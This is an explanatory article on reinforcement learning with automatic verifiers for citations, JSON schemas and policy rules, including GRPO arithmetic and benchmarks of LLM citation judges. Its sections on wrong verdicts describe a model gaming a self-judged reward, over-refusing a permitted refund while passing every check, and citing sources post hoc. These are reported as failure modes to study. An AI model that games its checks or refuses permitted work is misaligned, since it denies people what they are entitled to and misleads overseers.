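# Training language models with automatic checks on citations, output schemas and policy compliance

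## How does an automatic check become a training signal?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further to behave in particular ways. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For several years the score came mostly from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An automatic check, or verifier, can replace the reward model. A verifier is any program or model that judges an output and returns a verdict or a score. The best-known verifiers check mathematics and computer code. Others check whether a citation supports its claim, whether an output fits the data format that other software expects, and whether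 a response or action follows written rules.

A single request can need all three checks. Suppose a shopper asks an online shop on 4 June to refund headphones bought on 15 May. The shop's model has to reply with a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data) containing three fields: the answer to the customer, the address of a help page that supports it, and the action for the shop's software to take. The shop's written policy, which the model must follow, allows refunds for 30 days after purchase and only store credit after that. A good reply therefore parses as JSON, cites a page that states the 30-day limit, and orders the refund.

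### The training loop

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert summarises the method as a short cycle: sample several answers to many questions, take gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeat. For the headphones request, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The training program sends the same request to the model several times. Sampling is partly random, so the replies differ. Each complete reply is a rollout; for an agent, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions.
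2. The verifiers score each rollout. The simplest scheme gives 1 if all three checks pass and 0 if any of them fails.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the scores of the other rollouts and computes an advantage, a number for how much better or worse than its siblings the rollout did.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

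The updated model then produces the next batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step.

Step 3 needs a yardstick for "typical". The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization, where "policy" is the field's word for the model in training) dispenses with that network and uses the other rollouts in the group. The group-relative advantage of rollout i is

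A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group.

In a group of four replies to the headphones request, two are right, one cites the shipping page, and one has a stray comma that breaks the JSON. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Each is 0.5 above or below the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternatives to GRPO's loss function, lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on. Only the relative differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 10, 10, 0, 0 would give the same advantages. So would 1, 1, ⅔, ⅔, which the group would earn if each reply got a third of a point for each check it passed.

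In step 4, GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the rollout's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that produced it. It clips this ratio to keep any single update from changing the model too much, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The penalty usually uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

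In this form of GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The reply that cited the shipping page had valid JSON, but the update makes that JSON less likely along with the bad citation. This wastes some of the update, but over many groups valid JSON appears more often in replies that pass than in those that fail, so on balance the updates favour it. The result is a verifier-weighted signal, in which the weighted verdicts of one or more verifiers determine whether training makes each output more or less likely, and by how much.

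*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. With 16 rollouts and a single success, the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If the verifier passed that one rollout by mistake, the incorrect rollout gets the largest advantage in the group.

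### Saturation

Now suppose all four replies pass. Every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are therefore zero, and the verdicts contribute nothing to the update. The same happens when all four replies fail. A check is saturated when it returns the same verdict for nearly every rollout, and training on it then teaches the model almost nothing, however much computation goes into sampling.

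Saturation is a normal result of successful training. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, the number of prompts that the model always solved kept rising during the run, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch produced a gradient. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, may contain another case. Training on mathematics and formatting checks raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger model scored 93.5% before and after. The report attributes the larger model's lack of improvement to saturation. But that model also trained at a lower learning rate and barely moved from its starting point, which may be part of the explanation.

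*DAPO* addresses this by sampling more prompts than the batch needs and discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong, a procedure called dynamic sampling. It is still in use, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it. However, the number of rollouts needed rises quickly as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a prompt the model passes with probability p needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts to produce at least one pass and one failure. That is 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 90%, and about 100 at 99%.

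*DAPO* reports that filtering reached the same performance faster. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* cautions that the "steps" in such reports usually count updates, and that the sampling behind them can be several times larger. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that once accuracy had peaked, around step 75, runs with dynamic sampling improved less than runs without it. This is compatible with *DAPO*'s result, which concerns speed rather than where training ends up, but it does suggest that filtering has drawbacks. Filtering also cannot resolve what a saturated JSON check means, because the advantages are zero whether the JSON is now always right or the check is too crude to tell good outputs from bad ones.

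### Filter, preference pair or online reward

The loop above uses the verdict as an online reward. The verifier scores new outputs from the current model, and the next update uses those scores directly. The verdict also has two older, simpler uses.

A developer can use an automatic check as a filter by sampling many outputs, discarding those that fail, and fine-tuning the model on the rest. DeepSeek's pipeline for R1 includes a round of this, called rejection sampling, between two stages of reinforcement learning.

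Developers can also use verdicts to label preference pairs, usually for training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. It needs no separate reward model and, in its standard form, no new sampling during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, built such pairs by sampling five responses per question and having a language model pick the best and the worst. A developer with a verifier can instead pair a response that passed with one that failed.

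The three uses extract different things from the same verdicts:

| Verdicts for four rollouts | Filter | Preference pairs | Online reward (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Imitate the two that passed | Up to four pairs | Advantages +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Imitate all four | No pairs | No signal |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nothing to imitate | No pairs | No signal |

If a check only filters outputs, the model trains on those that pass and learns nothing from failures. It also keeps training on prompts it already handles, which is harmless if the check's verdicts are right but reinforces bad behavior if they are wrong.

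The other difference is which outputs the verifier scores. With a filter or with pairs, it typically scores one batch from one fixed version of the model, and a person can inspect that batch before training starts. In online training, it has to score whatever the model produces at step 5,000, including kinds of output that nobody had in mind when they wrote the check.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, changing what the reward measured seems to have helped more than moving from preference pairs to an online reward. Their small starting model averaged 29.3 over five tests of open-ended writing and instruction following. DPO raised that to 33.1, GRPO with a learned reward model to 33.7, and GRPO with their own automatic checks to 36.4. A model about twice the size showed the same pattern (44.0, 44.5 and 46.4). The online reward therefore seems to have added about half a point, and the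 switch to automatic checks two or three, though the comparison isn't clean because the DPO labels and the reward model came from different sources.

### Programs, reference answers and judges

Verifiers come in three kinds, and they fail in different ways.

A deterministic program, such as a JSON parser, always returns the same verdict for the same output. Lambert's example is a request for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the code and checks two simple cases and whether the tenth number is 55. It gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, so many different functions could earn the reward.

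To check a model's answer against a reference, someone must first have written down the right answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 puts its final answer in a marked box, and the verifier extracts the contents and compares them with 77. When the reference is a sentence instead of a number, the comparison may need a model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward system that uses both kinds of comparison. For tasks such as creative writing, which have no reference answer, a model scores the response without one.

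The last kind is the LLM judge, a language model that reads the output and a question about it and returns a verdict. A judge can assess nearly anything, but its reliability varies widely. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked judges of four sizes yes-or-no questions about 518 hand-labelled responses, such as whether a response contained an apology. The largest judge was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than a coin toss. They also observed that judges do better on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against a whole written policy at once. Checklists use the same idea. The judge rules on each requirement separately, and the reward is the fraction met. In an example from *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and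 no use of the word "travel", and a response that meets two of the three requirements earns ⅔.

How do the checks on the headphones reply map onto these kinds?

- **The format.** This is a job for a program from start to finish. Schema validity means that the output parses and that its fields, types and allowed values match a formal description, and software can settle all of that exactly. Whether the values are true is another matter.
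- **The refund rule.** The 30-day limit is arithmetic on two dates, so a program can enforce it. A program that allows or denies an action under a written policy is a gate. If the policy also asks for a courteous tone, a judge has to assess that part.
- **The citation.** A program can confirm that the help page exists and that any quoted words appear on it. Citation support, the property that the page states or entails the claim, depends on meaning. It takes an LLM judge or another trained model, sometimes with the help of a reference passage that a person has marked in advance.

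*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommends rule-based checks wherever possible, arguing that they resist manipulation. That is reasonable, but these checks can still be wrong. *Tulu 3* reports that models in its evaluation often solved a mathematics problem correctly but wrote the answer in an unexpected format. Extracting the answer in three ways instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points, with no improvement in the models themselves.

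### Where the names come from

The literature has three labels for this kind of training, and they overlap untidily.

The term "verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3*, which introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is a constant if a deterministic function marks the answer correct and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for drift. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name is broader because unit tests and formatting checks can verify answers that have no single correct text.

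"Rule-based rewards" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the rules are code, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, credits that model's success with making the term popular. For Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, a rule is an English sentence, such as "refusals should not be judgmental", which an LLM judge applies. *AutoRule* (2025) groups both approaches with Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind system whose rule checker learned from violations that human raters had marked. DeepSeek chose coded rules for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during long training runs. An LLM judge is itself a neural network, so this argument for "rule-based rewards" does not support OpenAI's version.

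*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) popularized the newest label, "rubric rewards." A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge scores separately. In that paper, a language model writes a rubric for each question and marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that rubrics are used for tasks with no verifiable answer and, alongside exact checks, for tasks that have one.

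### Wrong verdicts and wrong lessons

A verifier can pass a bad output, which is a false accept, or fail a good one, which is a false reject. Suppose a reply says that the shop pays for return postage and cites the returns page, which says that the customer pays. A judge that checks only whether the page is about return postage will falsely accept the citation. If another reply correctly says that the shopper has until 14 June, which is 30 days after 15 May, a judge that checks for the phrase "30 days" will falsely reject it.

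Errors like these make the score of a one-off evaluation less accurate, and in training they also change the model's behaviour, because the algorithm raises the probability of whatever passes. Over-optimisation is training that raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. For example, if sentences copied from the help page always pass the citation check, the shop's model might learn to copy more of them. Its citation score would climb while customers stopped getting answers to their questions. Dash and colleagues measured an extreme case, in which one model both wrote the answers and judged them. The model came to approve almost everything it wrote, so its reward rose, but its accuracy on an independent test of instruction following fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

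Over-refusal means declining requests that the written policy permits or, for an agent, withholding permitted actions. It can arise even when every check gives the correct verdict. Suppose the shop's model tells our shopper that it cannot discuss refunds and cites the contact page. The JSON is valid, the contact page supports the reply's few claims, and a check that looks only for forbidden refunds finds none. The reply passes all three checks, but a customer who was entitled to a refund doesn't get one. If such replies pass more reliably than real answers, which can go wrong in many ways, the advantage formula will favour them.

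The obvious countermeasure is to penalize unhelpful replies. Mu and colleagues included requests that the model should answer among their roughly 6,700 safety conversations, some of them borderline, such as a request to classify harmful text without producing any. Their example rules for these requests rank a reply that does not comply as unacceptable.

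## What can a verifier check about a citation, and how accurately?

The headphones reply cites a help page for its claim that the shop gives refunds for 30 days. Checking whether that citation is correct can involve up to six different questions, and no single checker can cover them all.

| Question | For the headphones reply | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Has the shop ever had a page at this address? | A program with records to search |
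| Does the link open? | Does the address return a page today? | A program |
| Is the source relevant? | Is the page about refunds? | An LLM judge |
| Does it support the claim? | Does the page give a 30-day limit? | An LLM judge or another trained model |
| Did the claim need a citation? | The refund limit does, "happy to help" doesn't | An LLM judge or a person |
| Did the model use the source? | Did "30 days" come from the page or from the model's memory? | Experiments on the model |

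### Does the source exist, and does the link open?

A browser shows the same error for a page that a website has deleted and for an address that a model made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates the two by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, and if there is none, the model probably invented the address, though the archive may have missed a real page. Across more than 220,000 links, 5–18% did not open and 3–13% had no archived copy, depending on the model. When models could use the paper's link checker to correct their own answers, dead links fell to under 1%.

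Lookups can also miss real sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that an existence checker built on scholarly indexes, used on its own, classified only 46% of 50 citations correctly.

### From a report to a list of verdicts

The remaining questions involve comparing a claim with a text. Research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, can attach a hundred or more citations to a single report, so developers automate the comparison. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a typical pipeline:

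1. A parser finds every citation in the report and splits the text into sentences. This takes no language model.
2. The parser pairs each sentence with its sources. A link at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it.
3. A program fetches each cited page and records whether it opened.
4. An LLM judge reads each claim next to the text of its source and answers two yes-or-no questions. Is the page on the same topic? Does it support the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

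Errors can occur before the judge reads anything. If a writer puts one link after four sentences and means it only for the last, step 2 pairs it with all four, and the other three may fail. Taking a sentence out of context can also make it uncheckable, since a judge can't assess "It expires after 30 days" without knowing what "it" is. Fetching pages fails fairly often too. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine search and research systems and could not read about 15% of the links because of paywalls and missing pages. It excluded those sources from the calculations that needed page text, whereas Onweller and colleagues count an inaccessible page as a broken link.

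Some claims need two sources to support them. Suppose the shop's reply says that the shopper has until 14 June, and cites both the order record, which gives the purchase date, and the help page, which gives the 30 days. Neither source states the deadline, so a judge that tests the claim against each source separately may reject both citations. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead joins all the passages that a statement cites and tests them together with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. However, a useless citation can pass this test if it is joined with a good one.

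The pipeline then has to turn its verdicts into a score. The obvious score is the share of citations that hold up, but it ignores claims with no citation. *DeepTRACE* therefore fills in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in grid C is 1 if the statement cites the source, and a cell in grid S is 1 if the source supports the statement. The audit then computes

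citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

where each sum runs over all the cells. In the paper's example, an answer makes seven citations, four of them accurate, and its sources support its statements in ten places. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A model that cited only its safest claims could raise the first number while lowering the second.

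Neither formula accounts for which claims needed a source. Qian and colleagues explain that Attributable to Identified Sources, the human procedure that many automatic checks imitate, starts with that question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations, all of which could be accurate, to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know.

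### How accurate are the judges?

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) tested the judging step on its own. In one test item, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites an OpenStax calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining them as infinite sums. A good judge should pass the citation on relevance and fail it on support.

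To build the test, Leung and colleagues generated a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. They used 19 kinds of edit, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to a real page on the wrong subject. The pipeline extracted 624 claim–citation pairs, with two questions per pair, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

Six language models judged every pair, and a person reviewed their verdicts to produce the gold labels, the answers that count as correct. The reviewer confirmed the 870 decisions on which all six models agreed and settled the other 378 individually. By these labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. The support rate was deliberately low to make the test hard.

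The table gives two measures of how well each of eight judges did on this test. F1 combines precision (the share of passed citations that are good) with recall (the share of good citations that pass). Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the judge agrees with the gold labels and p_e is how often it would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

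| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
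| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |

The judges' intervals for support all overlap, so the benchmark doesn't show which judge is best on it. Price doesn't help in choosing a judge either. Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, did best on relevance.

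The relevance F1 scores are inflated because 79.3% of the sources are relevant. A program that passed every source would score about 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges, but its kappa would be zero, so kappa is the better guide. Part of the problem is that the relevance prompt also has the judges check whether the page provides supporting information for the claim, and they disagreed about sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim, as the calculus textbook does.

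Verifiers with similar F1 scores can also make opposite mistakes. On support, GPT-5.4-mini has an F1 score of 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B has 0.649, but GPT-5.4-mini falsely rejected 18.3% of the good citations and GPT-OSS-120B falsely rejected 47.0%. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini falsely accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. If used as a source of reward, GPT-5.4-mini would reinforce a fair number of unsupported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B would withhold reward from almost half of the supported ones.

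Leung and colleagues conclude that judges are mainly too strict about support, because the judges caught at least 86% of the altered claims for every kind of edit, but this doesn't seem right for every judge. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4-mini made about 71 false accepts and 21 false rejects. Many of the 71 may be claims that nobody altered but whose sources never supported them. The benchmark appears to contain many such claims, since about 40% of the claims were unaltered and only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported.

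The benchmark also consists of a single document, and two of the eight judges were among the six models that helped label it. Because the reviewer started from those models' verdicts, the labels may be biased towards mistakes that language models share.

### How many of the passed citations are good?

How much you can trust a verifier's pass depends on both its false-accept and false-reject rates and the share of the citations it checks that are good.

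If a judge falsely accepts 10% of bad citations and falsely rejects 20% of good ones, the share of its passes that are wrong depends on how many of the citations are good. With 18 good citations out of 100, roughly the proportion in the benchmark, the judge would pass about 8 of the 82 bad citations and 14 of the 18 good ones, so over a third of its passes would be wrong. With 80 good citations out of 100, it would pass 2 bad citations and 64 good ones, so only about 3% of its passes would be wrong.

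These illustrative rates are fairly close to real ones. Of the roughly 165 citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted as supporting their claims, about 43% were bad. The stricter GPT-OSS-120B accepted 73, of which about 16% were bad.

This matters most for a model that starts training with mostly unsupported citations. At that stage, a pass is most likely to be a verifier error. Passes are also rare, and GRPO gives a rare pass in a group an especially large advantage.

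### Near misses and second opinions

Error rates also depend on how a citation is wrong. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs so that they pointed to either an unrelated case or the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right legal topic.

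Some models caught more wrong pages by flagging more citations overall, including valid ones. In the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of the wrong pages and 4.1% of the valid citations, while GPT-4o flagged 60.6% of the wrong pages and 34.9% of the valid citations. Telling the models to check the cited page specifically also increased both the errors caught and the false alarms. The models may have been right in a few of the cases counted as misses, since a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same claim. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the test's labels 84–88% of the time.

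Other legal checkers appear more accurate. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, found that its judge agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.82. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for auditing legal answers, the checker caught 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. But that test used only claims on which the annotators agreed, which are probably easier to judge.

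Leung and colleagues suggest that combining several judges could reduce noise. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) objects that this only averages the judges' standards, and that without human labels there is no way to know whether the average is accurate. Averaging can cancel mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but all eight of Leung and colleagues' judges passed too few sources on relevance, so a vote among them would probably be too strict as well.

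### What do deployed research systems get wrong?

Onweller and colleagues ran their pipeline on reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of sources were relevant. Support was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% on support, but the accuracy of that score depends on the judge's error rates. If the judge made errors at the rates of GPT-5.4-mini in Leung's benchmark, the true figure would be about 50%. At the error rates of GPT-OSS-120B, it would be about 90%. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is a small sample for telling these cases apart.

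Their second experiment is less affected by this problem because it compares each model with itself under the same kind of judge. They varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make before writing. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The paper's headline figure, a drop of "approximately 42%", is the average of these two falls in percentage points. They attribute the decline to information overload. Alternatively, longer searches may lead to more detailed reports, whose claims are harder to support and to match to the right source. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, so overload would have to set in very early.

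*DeepTRACE* put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025 and made about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement. Citation accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 31.4% for its ordinary web search mode. The abstract gives a range of 40–80%, which seems to cover only the research agents. The lower end of that range is uncertain because the paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

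The audit also shows why one score is not enough. You.com's research agent had an accuracy of 72.3%, but 74.6% of its relevant statements were not supported by any source it listed. These numbers are rough, because the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs. The systems have also changed since 2025.

### Did the model use the source?

Even a perfect support check doesn't settle the last question in the table. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that says Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct, and the output is the same as if the model had read the document first. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

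Where an answer came from matters when the source changes, even if a customer who gets the right refund may not care. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its help page, a model that reads the page will give the new limit, but one that answers from memory may still promise 30 days and cite the page that now contradicts it.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for post-rationalization. They took a phrase from the model's answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. If a citation reflects where the answer came from, the added phrase shouldn't change it. When they added the phrase to a document that the model had considered relevant but left uncited, the model cited that document in 57% of the cases where the original statement reappeared.

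*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search.) In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

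This happened for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third, and one in 34 on a set based on other web pages. These rates are hard to compare with the earlier 57% because the model, the prompt and the scoring all differed. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and, after the planting, the cartoon summary did contain some of the answer's words.

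The test can catch a citation that depends on surface wording, but a citation that doesn't change isn't proof that the model used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs can never show whether it did. The paper uses activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs of a model to find the components that influence its citations. This research method is much harder to turn into a routine check than a link test or a judge's verdict.

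Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. None followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and one, R-Search, followed them slightly more often on the web-page questions. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit or one that appears only during a search. The lack of a measurable improvement is unsurprising, because the agents' rewards depended on their final answers and, for R-Search, also on steps of the search, so training didn't penalize them for citing the wrong passage.

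## What happens when models are trained on citation rewards?

The first prominent models trained to cite sources learned from human comparisons of answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and wrote answers with references, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotes. Both projects trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its reward model gave its best candidate answer a low score. In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained a model with separate rewards for correct answers and for good citations. Newer projects mostly use automatic checks instead of human comparisons.

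The four designs all train with GRPO but check different things. A student project at Stanford rewarded the model for citing references that exist. Ground-GRPO rewards answers that the documents support, and refusals when the documents contain no answer. DR Tulu scores every claim in a long report. CaRR checks whether the cited pages support each step between a question and its answer.

### Existence only

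In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 Stanford course report, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions with references. The model had no search tool, so it had to cite from memory. Before training, 85.5% of its references failed the existence check.

The checker looks up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large indexes of scholarly work. If the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, the checker tests whether the DOI leads to a work with the cited title. Otherwise it searches for the title and authors and accepts a close enough match. An answer with N references then earns

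R = (N_valid − 2·N_invalid) / N − 0.1·k / |S|

where |S| is the number of sentences and k is the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references earns −1.

If v is the share of references that are valid, the reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2, ignoring the small term for uncited sentences. An answer with no references gets −1, so citing gives a higher reward only when more than a third of the references are valid. In one test answer about irritable bowel syndrome, two of the untrained model's eight references were valid. That gives −1.25, so the model would have scored higher with no references.

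On average, a model that never cited anything would have scored higher throughout training, since the mean reward on the test questions was −1.56 at the start and only −1.31 at its best. But the trained model kept giving seven or eight references per answer, probably because GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples. Goyal used four rollouts per question, and if all of them included references, there was no answer without references to reinforce. If the model had sometimes omitted its references, it might have learned to always omit them.

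The training questions were about COVID-19, and the test consisted of 40 other medical questions with four answers each. After 750 steps, the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of verified references had risen from 168 to 287. With further training, the fabricated share rose again to 79.7%, although a change that small could be noise. A smaller Llama model also performed best at step 750.

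This is a student report with one random seed and 40 test questions, and Goyal chose the best checkpoint using those same questions, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The improvement seems real, since 30 of the 40 questions improved and the share of answers in which every reference was fabricated fell from 39% to 28%. But it is small. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and without this training fabricated 68.5% of its references, a smaller share than the trained 8B model. The results of the link checker described earlier suggest that letting a model check its references while it answers may work much better than training it to remember them.

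Some of the gain may also come from leaving out DOIs, which are checked more strictly. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, and a reference without one only has to resemble something in the index. Goyal sees the drop as more careful citing, because an invented DOI often leads to the wrong paper.

Goyal's audit for reward hacking found no recycled references or padding. Answers with positive rewards averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at the peak, which Goyal calls decisive evidence that the model had stopped earning reward by citing sparsely. But only about 2% of the answers had positive rewards, so each average covers at most four answers. The checker's error rates also rest on a small sample. It accepted no fakes in a set of 47 references, but it rejected only 12, so the set contained at most 12 fakes.

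The clearest side effect was that the model cited famous papers more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This helped on common topics, where the best-known paper is often a good source. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that effect, while the trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. All of these papers earn the same reward because they all exist.

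### Support and refusal

To reward citations that support the claims they are attached to, the checker needs the text of the source. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave the model each question with a set of retrieved documents. Their method, Ground-GRPO, has two stages.

In stage 1 the model trains on 300 questions that the documents answer. A statement that contains the reference answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if an entailment model judges that its citation supports it, and loses 0.5 otherwise, so a correct statement with a bad citation earns nothing, the same as a wrong statement. The model also earns up to 2 points for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, and it gets none of the other rewards if the tags are wrong.

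Stage 2 uses 3,000 questions, and the documents answer only half of them. It adds a reward for refusing at the right time:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 0.5, plus the stage 1 rewards | 0 |
| Documents don't contain it | 0 | Up to 1 |

A program recognizes refusals by comparing the output with a standard sentence of apology. A refusal in very different words counts as an answer.

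These numbers determine how confident the model should be before it answers, as in any scheme that rewards abstention. Suppose the expected reward for the content of an answer is 1 when the documents contain the answer. Answering an answerable question then earns 1.5 in total, and refusing an unanswerable one earns 1, so the model should answer if it estimates at least a 40% chance that the documents contain the answer. If the expected reward for content is 0, the threshold rises to 67%.

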